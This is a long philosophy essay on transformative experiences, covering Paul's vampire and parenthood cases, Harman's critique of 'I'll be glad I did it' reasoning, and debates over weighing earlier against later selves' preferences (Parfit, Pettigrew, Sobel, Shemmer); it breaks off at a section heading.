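# Transformative experiences and the authority of a changed later self

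## Choices that change the values of the person who makes them

A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned in any other way and also changes what she cares about most. The term comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who wrote a 2014 book about it. Possible examples include having a first child, emigrating, going to war and converting to a religion. These experiences interest philosophers largely because people often have to decide whether to undergo them, and in deciding, a person partly chooses the standards by which she will later judge the decision. A woman who never wanted children may have one, come to value parenthood above almost everything else, and say she is glad she did. Her gladness may not show that she chose well, because it rests on standards that she did not hold when she chose and that her earlier self might have rejected.

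"Earlier self" and "later self" are convenient terms for one person before and after a change of values. They do not imply that there are two people.

### Paul's definition

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) distinguishes the two parts of a transformative experience in the strict sense. An experience is epistemically transformative if it is of a kind new to the person and she can know what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative if it changes a core preference or her sense of what kind of person she is. Seeing red for the first time is epistemically transformative but usually not personally transformative.

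Paul's best-known illustration is an offer from Dracula. A person has one chance, at midnight, to become a vampire. A trusted friend who has already become one says he was revolted at first by the idea of drinking blood, but is now certain that she would be happy too. He adds that she will have to become a vampire to understand why. So she does not know what the life would be like, and she can expect to end up wanting things that now disgust her. Paul also questions whether vampires' testimony can be trusted, since they have a reputation for manipulation and the bite itself may have twisted their desires. The same doubt applies to other transformations, because only people who have been changed by them can report on them from the inside.

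Parenthood is the main real-life example. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) stressed the attachment between a parent and one particular child, whose character nobody knows in advance. Many parents afterwards care about different things, and some describe themselves as different people. Paul does not claim that it always goes well. Some parents get roughly what they expected, some find that trading freedom for family does not suit them, and others are changed by becoming parents until they welcome changes they had not foreseen. Pereira, in *Transformative Experiences*, points out that no event transforms everyone who goes through it. Someone who brought up a much younger brother may learn little that is new from having a child of her own.

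### Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions

Before Paul, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compared decision theory, the formal theory of rational choice, with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but breaks down for very small and very large ones. In her sense, a decision is small when no reason favours any option over another. The Oxford University Press blog (2021) gives the example of a shopper picking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes. Big decisions alter the core of the person who makes them.

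*Opting*, a mid-1980s version of Ullmann-Margalit's paper, lists four features of these decisions. They are likely to transform the person's central beliefs and desires abruptly, not gradually as happens with age. They are impossible or prohibitively difficult to reverse. The person knows both of these things when she decides. And the option she turns down keeps what Ullmann-Margalit called a shadow presence in her life, as a yardstick for how that life has gone. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved.

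She distinguished such decisions from conversion and drifting. A convert feels that she has no choice, and afterwards regards her former life as wrong or even wicked. A drifter takes one small step after another and sees only in hindsight that these steps have determined the course of her life. Both can end up with new values that they firmly approve of, without ever having weighed the change.

On the usual account, a person acts rationally if she takes the best means to her desires, given her beliefs. Ordinary learning changes particular beliefs and leaves the rest of her outlook in place, so she can in principle calculate the result. A big decision is harder because it changes what Ullmann-Margalit called the person's rationality base, including how she assigns probabilities and values. Ullmann-Margalit compared this to the moment when a drawing flips and background becomes figure, because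 the person notices different things and counts different things as evidence. Her principles of reasoning may stay the same, but she has to use her present outlook to choose between outlooks she cannot yet take up.

Ullmann-Margalit advised breaking a big decision into smaller ones where possible. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before she accepts a chair there. This makes the early steps reversible, but it does less about the change of standards, because each step may slightly alter the person who judges the next one.

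A note in Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 paper describes a man who was reluctant to become a father. Parenthood had turned his friends into what the note calls the "boring type", and he did not want to end up like them. He had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit observed that the old person had preferred not to have the new person's preferences, while the new person approved of having them. She asked whether he had chosen rightly and who was in a position to answer, but left both questions open.

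### Facts, tastes and values

People change their minds about past choices for many reasons, most of which raise no such puzzle. Suppose a woman turns down a job because she believes the city is dangerous, then learns from crime figures that it is safe and regrets her decision. She cared about safety then and still does, so her later judgement corrects the earlier one by a standard that both share.

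Acquiring a taste is a little different. Paul imagines a traveller in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never tried. Descriptions of durian range from vanilla ice cream eaten beside a sewer to ambrosia. If she tries it and comes to love it, she gains a preference that her earlier self had nothing against. She wanted a pleasant breakfast, and the new taste gives her another way to have one.

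The man who became boring had a different complaint. He knew roughly what parents were like and may well have believed that they enjoyed themselves, but he objected to being someone who enjoyed that. When a change affects a person's values in this way, the later self's satisfaction cannot settle the dispute, which is about whether that satisfaction is worth having. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, reserves the term "radical change" for cases in which several core values change, or some deeper feature of a person's psychology does, such as a personality trait.

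The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes a starker example from Derek Parfit. A young Russian with socialist ideals stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose those ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if that happens. He can easily foresee that the rich man he might become would be content, but this does not comfort him.

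The boundaries between changes of taste, belief and values are not sharp. A vampire's liking for blood is a taste, but one that many people would now find monstrous, and the apostle Paul's conversion on the road to Damascus changed both his beliefs and his way of life. A rough test is to imagine that the earlier self knows all the relevant facts, including that she will enjoy the result. If she would still object, the conflict is between values. People seem to make a similar distinction. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, participants treated changes in morality and personality as the most drastic, and they rated unwelcome changes as more drastic than welcome ones. A person who likes what she has become may therefore underestimate how much she has changed.

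### Whose utilities?

The standard account of rational choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. A utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

She then takes the option with the highest total. Suppose a woman thinks that if she has a child, there is a 0.8 probability that family life will go well and a 0.2 probability that it will go badly. In the invented numbers below, the upper row gives her utilities now, and the lower row gives those she would have as a parent.

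| | Child, goes well (0.8) | Child, goes badly (0.2) | Expected utility of a child | Utility of no child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 4 | −6 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Later self, as a parent | 10 | 3 | 8.6 | 1 |

By her present utilities, having a child has an expected utility of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, against 5 for staying childless, so she should stay childless. By the utilities she would have as a parent, having a child has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, against 1 for staying childless, so she should have the child. These verdicts conflict even if she and her later self agree on every fact and probability. The conflict remains if she follows a more cautious rule and compares only the worst outcome of each option, since her present utilities still favour no child (5 against −6) and her utilities as a parent still favour a child (3 against 1). If she stays childless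 and keeps her present values, she will approve of that choice too.

The formula does not determine which row to use. On the orthodox reading, a person uses her utilities at the time of choice. But Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) observe in *Expecting the Unexpected* that the standard theory then leaves open what weight her future preferences should have. If they deserve some, the theory is either incomplete or in need of an extension. Paul raises a problem with using the later utilities instead. In her talk she imagines a contentedly child-free person with overwhelming evidence that she would rate parenthood far higher once she was a parent. If maximising utility means using the later numbers, she ought to replace her present self with another, which Paul describes as a kind of self-alienation. Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted sum of the two rows, which requires a common scale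 for both selves. The rows can conflict even without a common scale, because each ranks the options on its own.

### The value of an unknown experience

Paul also objects that the woman could not fill in the table at all. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that a person who does not know what an experience is like cannot rationally assign it a value, and that without a value she cannot calculate an expected utility. On her view, a choice based on imagining parenthood is not rational, whether the woman decides to have a child or not. Dougherty and colleagues reply that a person can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Few people know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but everyone can tell that it is bad. Their main example is the Mystery Closet, a free fairground attraction that gives each visitor an experience almost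 nobody has had before. Thousands of customers have gone in, and all of them report that they greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it and so has good reason to go in. If the reports were evenly split, as they might be about durian, she could split her confidence evenly between liking the experience and disliking it, and still calculate an expected utility.

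This reply seems right about the closet. Paul accepts that testimony can be good evidence there, but she thinks reports about parenthood vary too widely for that. She also holds that people who rely on such reports are no longer choosing by what the life would be like for them. Her own solution is to choose for the sake of discovering who one will become. Dougherty and colleagues answer that messy evidence and changes of preference are both familiar problems, though they agree that the second is a real difficulty for decision theory. According to Marcus Arvan's survey for the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), several other critics likewise think that any problem comes from the personal part of the transformation.

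The closet example is persuasive partly because its customers presumably come out with their values unchanged. If what happened inside also made them value that experience above their friends and their work, their reports would be just as unanimous. The reports would still support the prediction that a newcomer will be pleased, but she could no longer tell from them whether she has reason now to want to be pleased in that way.

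### Endorsement, and what people infer from it

Endorsement here means preferring, all things considered, that things went as they did. It differs from feeling happy. A post from Oxford University Press describes how a parent might find much of the experience hard and still prefer being a parent, because becoming one has raised the value she places on it. Conversely, a cheerful physicist may wish, on reflection, that she had become a concert pianist. Endorsement always compares two lives, and the person who gives it has usually lived only one of them.

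Three different claims rest on it, and people slide easily from one to another.

The evidence claim is that later endorsement is a sign that an outcome is good. If a friend moved abroad and is glad she did, that gives some reason to think the move was good for her. But this sign can mislead. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post from Cardiff University, cites the psychologist Anat Bardi's suggestion that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join, so the friend may be judging the new country partly by its own standards. Elizabeth Harman examines when a person may rely on such a sign in advance, reasoning "I'll be glad I did it".

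According to the constitutive claim, endorsement makes the outcome good. On this view, the approval of the man who became boring settles whether fatherhood was good for him. An awkward consequence of this much stronger thesis is that if he had stayed childless and approved of that, the childless life would have been good too. The claim therefore gives him no guidance unless one approval somehow counts for more than the other.

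The permission claim is that a person's later endorsement of a change justifies someone else who brought it about. In Paul's 2014 book, a vampire bites a vegetarian neighbour, a practising Buddhist, against her will, and she now loves her new existence as a vampire. Her attacker might cite her delight in his defence. We can accept that she is delighted, and even that she is better off, and still deny that he was entitled to bite her.

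These differences matter wherever later approval is the test of success. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, defend policies that steer people's choices if those people end up better off "as judged by themselves", and developers sometimes train an AI system on its users' ratings. If the policy or system also changes the people who judge it, their approval may be only a result of that change, and anyone who relies on it has to say which of the three claims it is meant to support.

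## The argument "I'll be glad I did it"

People rely on the evidence claim in advance whenever they settle a choice by asking how they will feel about it afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts from a small example. One evening she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. Her Paper Argument has a single premise:

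1. If I work on the paper, I will be glad that I did.
2. So I should work on the paper.

This looks like good reasoning, and people use it for larger choices too. Someone might be choosing between a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks and a job that pays enough and leaves him far more time for his family. If he can see that he would be glad he took the second job, he seems to have learned that he should take it.

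Other arguments of the same form are much less convincing. In the Teenage Mother Argument, a fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. She knows motherhood would be easier later, and that a baby now would damage her education and probably her working life. She also knows she would love the child dearly and would never wish she had waited. She concludes that she should conceive now.

The Deafness Argument concerns a couple whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant, a device that surgeons place in the ear, would let him understand speech and learn to talk, although he would never hear as well as most people. The couple have deaf adult friends whose deafness has greatly shaped their characters, interests and friendships. Neither these friends nor their parents wish that the friends could have had the implant as babies. The couple foresee that if they refuse the operation, they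 will come to love Stevie as the deaf man he becomes and will be glad they refused. Stevie will probably be glad too. The couple conclude that they should refuse.

In the Army Argument, Harman imagines joining the reserves in peacetime. She does not now mind what others would call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher, more self-assured and more respectful of authority, and it would teach her to value these changes. So she would be glad she had joined. Harman thinks this argument goes wrong in the same way as the Teenage Mother Argument, though many people will find nothing wrong with it.

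Some arguments of this form fail because the later gladness is unreasonable or comes from misleading evidence. A drug might lead a person to make disastrous choices and be delighted with them, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that an expensive expedition had been worthwhile. Harman sets such cases aside and asks only about later gladness without these flaws. The young mother's gladness qualifies, because it is reasonable for her to love her child and she is not mistaken about any fact.

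### Reflection for Desires

To find the fault, Harman first looks for a principle that would make the reasoning good. She proposes one that she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably believes two things:

- at some later time she will reasonably prefer that *p* be true;
- at that time she will be no worse placed than she is now, either to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

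Then, according to the principle, she should now prefer that *p* be true. Preference here, like endorsement, is all things considered, so a person cannot consistently prefer both to eat a slice of cake and to leave it.

A fourteen-year-old who has decided to conceive can foresee that she will reasonably prefer to have done so, and she has no reason to expect her judgement to get worse. By Reflection for Desires, she should already prefer to conceive, so her decision seems correct. But if she were still undecided, she could not predict the later preference, because she would have it only if she conceived. The principle can therefore at most justify a decision that someone has already made.

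The model for this principle is a better-known one about beliefs, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, writes it as

Cr₁(X) = E₁(Cr₂(X))

Cr₁(X) is a person's present degree of confidence in X. The right-hand side is her expected future confidence, an average of the levels she might reach, weighted by how probable she now thinks each one is. Suppose a doctor expects a test result tomorrow. She thinks the result is equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% confident that her patient has an infection. Her confidence today should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

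This principle holds only under restrictions, as Spohn (2023) says is well known by now. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the critics' examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be thinking properly when he heard the sirens. The requirement that the person be no worse placed later is meant to exclude such cases.

Arntzenius formulates a parallel principle for desires, which says that how desirable a person finds something now should equal how desirable she expects to find it later. The principle allows for foreseen changes of taste, so a person may like bananas today and know that she will like oranges tomorrow. But she should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for it. Arntzenius illustrates the problem with a customer whose standing order is orange juice. Today she would pay 10 cents to have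 coffee instead in two days' time, and she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change the order back. The merchant can collect 20 cents from her and then serve the orange juice she would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that a customer who sees this coming could refuse the first trade, but he still finds such a foreseeable reversal worrying.

For his purposes he needs only a weaker principle, that new evidence should not by itself produce a foreseeable reversal of this kind. He compares the later self to a friend who has the same beliefs and values but has since learned something the friend is not allowed to pass on. It would be sensible to take that friend's advice. A blog post titled *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that this principle follows from the one about beliefs when a person's desires change only because she has learned something.

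Unlike the better-informed friend, the young mother doesn't gain any information that matters to the argument. At fourteen she could already foresee all of it, including her own later gladness. The change is that she comes to love someone. So Arntzenius's weaker principle can be true even if, as Harman argues, Reflection for Desires is false.

### Loving an actual child

Harman finds the young mother's later preference entirely reasonable. One might criticise that preference, instead of the principle, by saying that love has warped her judgement and she fails to see that it would have been better to wait. This criticism assumes that anyone who can tell that one course of events is better than another should prefer the better one, and Harman rejects that assumption. The mother may accurately see that in her twenties she would have been a more responsible parent, that she would have loved the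 child she had then, and that her life would have gone much better overall. She still does not wish that she had waited, because then the daughter she loves would not exist.

At fourteen, however, the girl has no daughter to love. She can only compare the prospect of a child now with the much better prospect of a child later, so she should prefer to wait. Her later preference is reasonable and foreseeable, and her judgement will be no worse then, but she should not have that preference yet. The case is therefore a counterexample to Reflection for Desires.

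It also shows why beliefs and preferences may differ. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change in the meantime. A later self with better evidence is therefore better at the same task, so it makes sense to treat her as an expert. Preferences would work the same way if they always aimed at whatever is best. But if it can be reasonable to prefer a loved one's existence to a better alternative, then reasonable preferences depend partly on whom one loves, which changes over time.

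Karen Bennett raised the worry that the same example would refute the principle about beliefs. Once she is a mother, the girl will believe that it is reasonable to prefer having conceived young, but at fourteen she could not reasonably believe this. Harman replies that the later belief is really that the preference is reasonable for her at that later time, which the girl can already believe at fourteen.

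Stevie's case goes further than the young mother's. Her daughter would never have lived if she had waited, so waiting would not have been better for the daughter, but Stevie exists whether or not he has the operation. Harman assumes that deafness limits a life in ways that deaf culture does not make up for. Given this assumption, the implant would have been better for Stevie, for his parents and overall. Yet when he is twenty, his parents love a man whose personality has grown out of his deafness. They can accept that the implant would have been better in all these ways and still reasonably not wish that he had become someone so different. While he is a baby, nobody yet loves the man he might become, so his parents do not have this reason to refuse the implant.

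Loving someone does not mean being glad of everything that has shaped her. A parent may wish that her child had never gone through a terrible ordeal, even one that changed the child's character somewhat. Harman also thinks these preferences are reasonable in themselves, not just good for parents to have, as a comforting illusion might be.

Salow, in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, describes a similar shift in a case where the choice does not affect who exists. A couple can adopt either Alfred or Bob. If they leave Alfred, competent foster parents will take him and he will have a reasonably satisfying life. If they leave Bob, he will almost certainly grow up miserable and isolated. Knowing this, they choose Alfred for his cute smile. They come to love him and are extremely glad of their choice, since it was best for Alfred and his welfare now has a special claim on them. Salow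 argues that their gladness does not make the choice right. Even if they had known that they would come to love Alfred, they would not have been entitled to give his welfare extra weight before they loved him.

Salow does think that later approval can make remorse inappropriate, and he argues more tentatively that it can do the same for blame by others. Approval can do this only if it rests on new values rather than new information. He imagines the painter Gauguin staking his family's savings on one roulette number and winning. This Gauguin is glad of the result, but he has no defence, because winning did not make the bet less reckless. The new values must also have a genuine claim on the person, such as the claim a child has on his parents. Otherwise, Salow observes, sufficiently perverse priorities could make any action look right.

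### The preferences of deaf adults

Some deaf advocates use a more general version of the Deafness Argument against giving babies implants at all. A deaf adult is glad that nobody cured her deafness. She thinks this preference is reasonable and that everyone should share it about her. She infers that everyone should have had the same preference when she was a baby. Since her case is not special, she concludes that nobody should cure deafness in any baby.

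Harman thinks the mistake is reasoning from the adult back to the baby. It is reasonable to value the adult as she is because deafness has helped to make her who she is, but deafness has not yet shaped the baby. People who are glad that their parents did not abort them reason in the same way when they argue against abortion. They claim that everyone should have had this preference when they were fetuses, and that other people's abortions are therefore wrong. Harman answers that a preference can be reasonable once a fetus has become a child with thoughts and relationships, even if it was not reasonable before.

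According to Harman, much of the opposition to implants comes from overlooking this point. Deaf adults who think it is reasonable to prefer their actual lives only if those lives are the best for them will hear a recommendation of the implant as a judgement on themselves. On her view, someone can value a deaf friend, not wish she were different, and still choose the implant for a baby.

### Gladness as evidence that can fail

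None of this discredits the Paper Argument. Working on the paper was the better choice, and Harman points out that this explains both why she would be glad and why she should work. So her gladness is a reliable sign that she should work, much as a falling barometer is a sign of rain because low pressure causes both. The fourteen-year-old will be glad because she will love her child, but she will love her child whether or not it was wise to conceive, so her gladness is very weak evidence that it was.

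Harman concludes that expected gladness is a defeasible reason for thinking that one should do something, meaning that other facts can cancel its force. She gives a partial list of facts that do so:

- The gladness would be unreasonable, as with the drug.
- It would come from misleading evidence, as with the explorer.
- It would come from love for someone or attachment to them, as with the young mother.
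- It would come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been, as with a deaf adult who cannot see herself in the hearing person she might have become.

A person reasons badly if she ignores one of these facts when it is obvious enough to her. If she does not know about it, she may reason well and still reach a false conclusion. For example, an explorer who has no idea that the evidence will mislead her is unlucky, but she has not reasoned badly.

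This is a qualified form of the evidence claim. Harman does not hold that gladness makes a choice correct. She contrasts her view with the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, on which the fact that a person's desires will be satisfied can itself make it true that she should act.

The last fact on the list causes the most difficulty for transformative experiences. People whose values have changed deeply often cannot identify with the person they would have been, and many say so. This will often cancel the evidence a future self provides in the choices for which people would most like to consult her. The choice may still have been good, but the reasons for it have to come from elsewhere. The fourteen-year-old can consider her education, her readiness to be a parent and the prospects of a child born later. In a 2015 paper whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, Harman argues that a woman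 can also rely on other people's testimony about the value of pregnancy and parenthood.

### When every option leads to approval

A quicker objection to the Teenage Mother Argument is that the same reasoning supports waiting. Suppose the girl waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties. She will love him, realise that he would not exist if she had conceived at fourteen, and be glad that she waited. So she can argue that she should conceive now because she will be glad she did, and also that she should wait because she will be glad she did. She cannot do both, so at least one of the arguments is bad.

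Conceiving now and waiting are both self-endorsing options, meaning that each would produce a later self who approves of having chosen it. The choice about Stevie's implant may be similar, since his parents would also come to love the hearing man he became. When every option is self-endorsing, the prediction "I'll be glad I did it" is true of all of them, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

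The example also refutes a weaker form of Reflection for Desires, on which a preference that one foresees reasonably having later is merely permissible now. On this version, the girl's expected gladness would show only that conceiving now is reasonable, and her expected gladness about waiting would show only that waiting is reasonable too. These conclusions are compatible, but Harman holds that the first is false. The girl's life will go so much better if she waits that it would be unreasonable to conceive now, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

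Another way to repair the argument is to say that one should choose the option one will be gladder to have chosen. Harman tests this on Mary, who has four children, a fulfilling career and barely enough money. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off, and she knows that she should not have another. If she does not, she will be quietly glad that she was sensible. If she does, she will love the child so much that she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, even though she will admit that it would have been wiser not to have it. The revised argument therefore implies that she should have the fifth child.

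Harman's explanation is that love produces stronger preferences than prudence does. The strength of a later preference therefore partly reflects the kind of attachment an option creates, and an option that creates passionate attachments will do well in the test whatever its merits. Conversion to a demanding religion would beat most alternatives, since Ullmann-Margalit's convert approves of her new life and also regards the old one as wrong.

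### Avoiding regret

A more promising principle uses regret as well as gladness. If a person knows that she will be glad if she does something and will regret not doing it otherwise, then she should do it, provided that both attitudes would be reasonable and neither would come from a worse grasp of the facts. This principle fits the Paper Argument if the person in that case would have regretted going to the film. It does not settle the fourteen-year-old's case, because she would not regret either choice. The principle applies only when a person would end up with the same preference whichever option she took, which makes it harder to suspect that the choice produced the preference.

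Arntzenius defends a related maxim, named after Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien", which says that a rational person should never be able to predict that she will wish she had decided otherwise. In a talk, Joyce (2009) distinguished a strong and a weak form of the idea. The strong form says that a person cannot rationally choose an act she knows she will regret once she has chosen it. The weak form forbids this only when she has an alternative she would not regret. Neither form helps a person choose between self-endorsing options, because she would regret none of them. A girl who conceives at fourteen, loves her child and is glad she had it has complied with both forms.

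Harman is not sure that even the principle about gladness and regret is true. Her examples show that a reasonable attachment can make someone glad of a choice she should not have made. Perhaps there are also reasonable aversions that would make someone regret a choice she should have made. If so, an action could be best in every way the person should care about, yet she would reasonably regret doing it and reasonably be glad if she had avoided it. The principle would wrongly support avoiding it.

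Harman looks for an example of a reasonable aversion in torture but does not find one. If a parent had to undergo torture to save her child's life, it does not seem that she could reasonably regret having done so. Harman leaves open whether there are any reasonable aversions. Jack Spencer (2021), in an abstract on PhilArchive, defends a comparable asymmetry about permissibility. An impermissible option can be permissible on the supposition that one takes it, but a permissible option cannot become impermissible in that way. If reasonable preferences behaved similarly, there would be no reasonable aversions. Showing that they do would need a separate argument, since an act can be permissible and still be regrettable.

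The same open question affects a simpler explanation of what goes wrong, suggested by Caspar Hare, that a person cannot justify an act by citing a fact that depends on her performing it. The fourteen-year-old will prefer to have conceived only if she conceives, so she cannot use that preference to justify conceiving. Harman replies that this would not explain every bad argument if there are reasonable aversions. Someone who should act but would be averse to the result will prefer not to have acted whichever option she takes. Her preference does not depend on her choice, so she could cite it under Hare's rule, although the reasoning is bad.

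This reply is only as strong as the case for reasonable aversions, and Harman gives no clear example of one. Hare's rule works well in the examples she does describe, but it may be too strict elsewhere. Under his rule, a man who would grow content in either of two jobs could not cite his expected contentment in the better one. On Harman's view, that contentment might still be some evidence unless one of the facts on her list cancelled it.

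### Is deafness worse?

The treatment of Stevie's case assumes that being deaf is considerably worse than hearing. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this, arguing that deafness is a difference and not a defect. She also criticises the idea that a deaf person's preference for her own life is adaptive, meaning that she is making the best of what she cannot change. Harman agrees that the preference is not misguided, but she denies that it shows a deaf life is as good as a hearing one.

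Much of her argument would survive if Barnes were right. To refute Reflection for Desires, she needs only the claim that parents are not obliged to prefer that their baby stay deaf, which would be true if neither life were better. The young mother's case is also a counterexample, and it does not involve deafness. The objection to the general argument about deaf babies would survive too, because it concerns only the step from the adult's preference to the baby's situation. But she would lose her most surprising conclusion, that a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way she should care about. The young mother's case cannot support this conclusion, since conceiving early was better for her daughter in at least one sense.

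Harman does not believe that parents should remove every trait that makes a child's life harder. On her view, parents in the United States who could change a child's race or sexual orientation would have no obligation to do so, although racism and homophobia burden many people there. She suggests that deafness is different because most of its burdens do not come from prejudice, but she calls the question hard. She also concedes that society could relieve some of those burdens but doesn't. The more of deafness's burdens society could relieve, the weaker her contrast with race and sexual orientation becomes.

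### Beyond loved ones

Philip Pettit worried that the counterexamples all involve loved ones. Reflection for Desires might then be sound everywhere else, including for most changes of career, taste or belief. Harman replies that once the general principle turns out to be false, there is no reason to believe a version with an exception for love.

She also applies the lesson to a case that doesn't involve a loved one. In Derek Parfit's example, a patient faces either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday he would choose Sunday. But if he wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether he had the Saturday operation, he will hope that he did, because then the pain is over. Some philosophers have called this bias towards the future irrational, arguing that a preference that is reasonable on Sunday must have been reasonable on Thursday too. That argument fails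 if what it is reasonable to prefer can change over time.

Harman's reply to Pettit seems too quick. A defender might have a reason to keep a restricted principle, since a later self with more experience and no special attachments looks like a good adviser. To answer this, it would help to know why the young mother's preference shifts, and there are rival explanations. In *The Ethics of Existence*, Setiya (2014) considers someone whose doctor says that any child she conceives in the next two months will have a serious disability, but also a life the child will be glad to have. According to a summary on PhilArchive, Setiya argues that people should often affirm ill-advised decisions, such as conceiving anyway, in retrospect because of the moral impact of the child's existence, not because of attachment or love.

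Setiya (2016), in *Retrospection*, defends a principle that would extend beyond the decision to have children. He argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give one reasons than to the fact that such reasons exist. Before she conceives, a girl can know that her child will have lovable qualities, but afterwards she knows what they are. The same might be true of a man who has spent thirty years in one profession and knows in detail what he would have missed. Salow extends the point to personal projects. When Gauguin leaves his family, painting is only a hobby to him and gives him little excuse. Once art has become central to his life, Salow suggests, it may have a claim on him that it did not have before.

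The Army Argument remains the hardest case. The recruit's later gladness will not come from a new love for someone, and joining need not be worse for her than staying at home, so the example cannot refute Reflection for Desires as the young mother's does. Harman could say that the recruit is glad because she can't identify with the person she would have remained. But the recruit might answer that the army has taught her to see her old habits more clearly. If she is right, her later judgement deserves some weight before she enlists, but she would be just as glad if the army had merely given her a liking for discipline.

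## Weighing the preferences of earlier and later selves

If a later self's judgement deserves some weight, a person needs to know how much. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who tries to ensure that his later self's judgement gets none. As a young socialist, he fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals, and he has seen other young socialists grow conservative with age. He signs a legal document that will give his father's estates to the peasants when his father dies. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, after he has grown conservative and his father has died, he asks her to revoke it.

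Parfit thinks the wife should refuse. This is puzzling, because the person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it. Parfit argues that, in a morally important sense, she did not make the promise to this man. The conservative husband can no more release her than a son can release his father from a promise to his mother. The young and old husbands are one person, but Parfit gives more weight to how closely two selves are connected by shared memories, beliefs and values, and those connections can weaken.

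The story is persuasive partly because readers sympathize with the young man's cause. Suppose instead that a grasping young heir makes his wife promise never to let him give land away, but at fifty the peasants' poverty makes him want to give some away. Few people would want her to keep the promise. The original case therefore does not show that an earlier self has authority just because it came first and asked for a promise.

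In Pettigrew's example, which has no wife or promise, Fernando's pension scheme offers to send 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in now, he cannot reverse the decision. He wants to opt in, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

### Following present preferences

The simplest advice to Fernando is to do what he wants now. Some philosophers defend this as a general view, known as currentism. They think only a person's present desires give her reasons, apart from reasons to take the means to what she desires. On this view, Fernando should opt in and the nobleman was right to bind himself.

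Currentism does worse when the present self is careless. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2019) gives the example of a fearless young hiker who walks along cliff edges without a rope. If he falls, he may be disabled and spend the rest of his life cursing his younger self, but he does not care now. A currentist has to say that his future suffering gives him no reason to be careful. In Pettigrew's milder example, Erik's pension scheme will, for an extra £50 this month, send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but will probably hate it by then.

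A currentist can explain why Erik's present desire gives him no reason to buy the trip, since he presumably wants to go on rides only while he enjoys them. Fernando's wish to help the poor does not depend on his continuing to have it. Parfit said the same of his own youthful wish to be a poet. Most people also have a present desire to be reasonably happy later, which gives them a reason to avoid future pain. The hiker is the hard case for a currentist because he seems to have no such desire.

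Shemmer defends a modified currentism. He thinks people often misjudge what they currently care about, so they can be justified in adopting a stable policy of giving some future concerns weight now. That may help with the hiker, whose indifference might be bravado, but it helps less with Fernando, who understands both his present wish and his future one.

### Following later preferences

The opposite advice is to use the preferences one will have when the outcome arrives. The philosopher David Sobel defends a principle that lends some support to this advice. According to Sobel, if a person will later have a reason to get something, she now has a reason to help bring it about. He wants to explain why even someone who is indifferent today to her future agony has a reason to avoid it. He argues that a person lasts through time, so the concerns of her later self are her own.

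Shemmer replies that this assumes what Sobel needs to prove. A woman's birthday ten years from now is her own, but that gives her no reason to celebrate it today. He also imagines learning that he will lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He doesn't think such a life is illegitimate, but he sees nothing attractive in it, and he doubts that he must start working now to help his later self get rich.

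Sobel's argument also seems to give authority to past desires, since those were the person's own too. He would then have to say that a childhood wish to be a fireman gives an adult a reason to join the fire brigade. Sobel tries to avoid this by counting only desires about the moment at which the person has them. But as Shemmer points out, that rules out ordinary desires, such as a desire this afternoon to dance tonight.

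Sobel claims only that later reasons count for something now. Under a stricter rule, later preferences would decide the matter, so Fernando should keep the money for his children and the nobleman should keep his land. Pettigrew rejects this rule because it gives too little weight to what people value now.

It also fails to give stable advice when the choice determines which preferences a person will have. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. Each option is the reverse of self-endorsing. Pettigrew's novelist Cheragh is in a similar position. Her planned novel would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards until the book fell short of them. She will therefore regret whichever choice she makes.

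### Comparing lives from the inside

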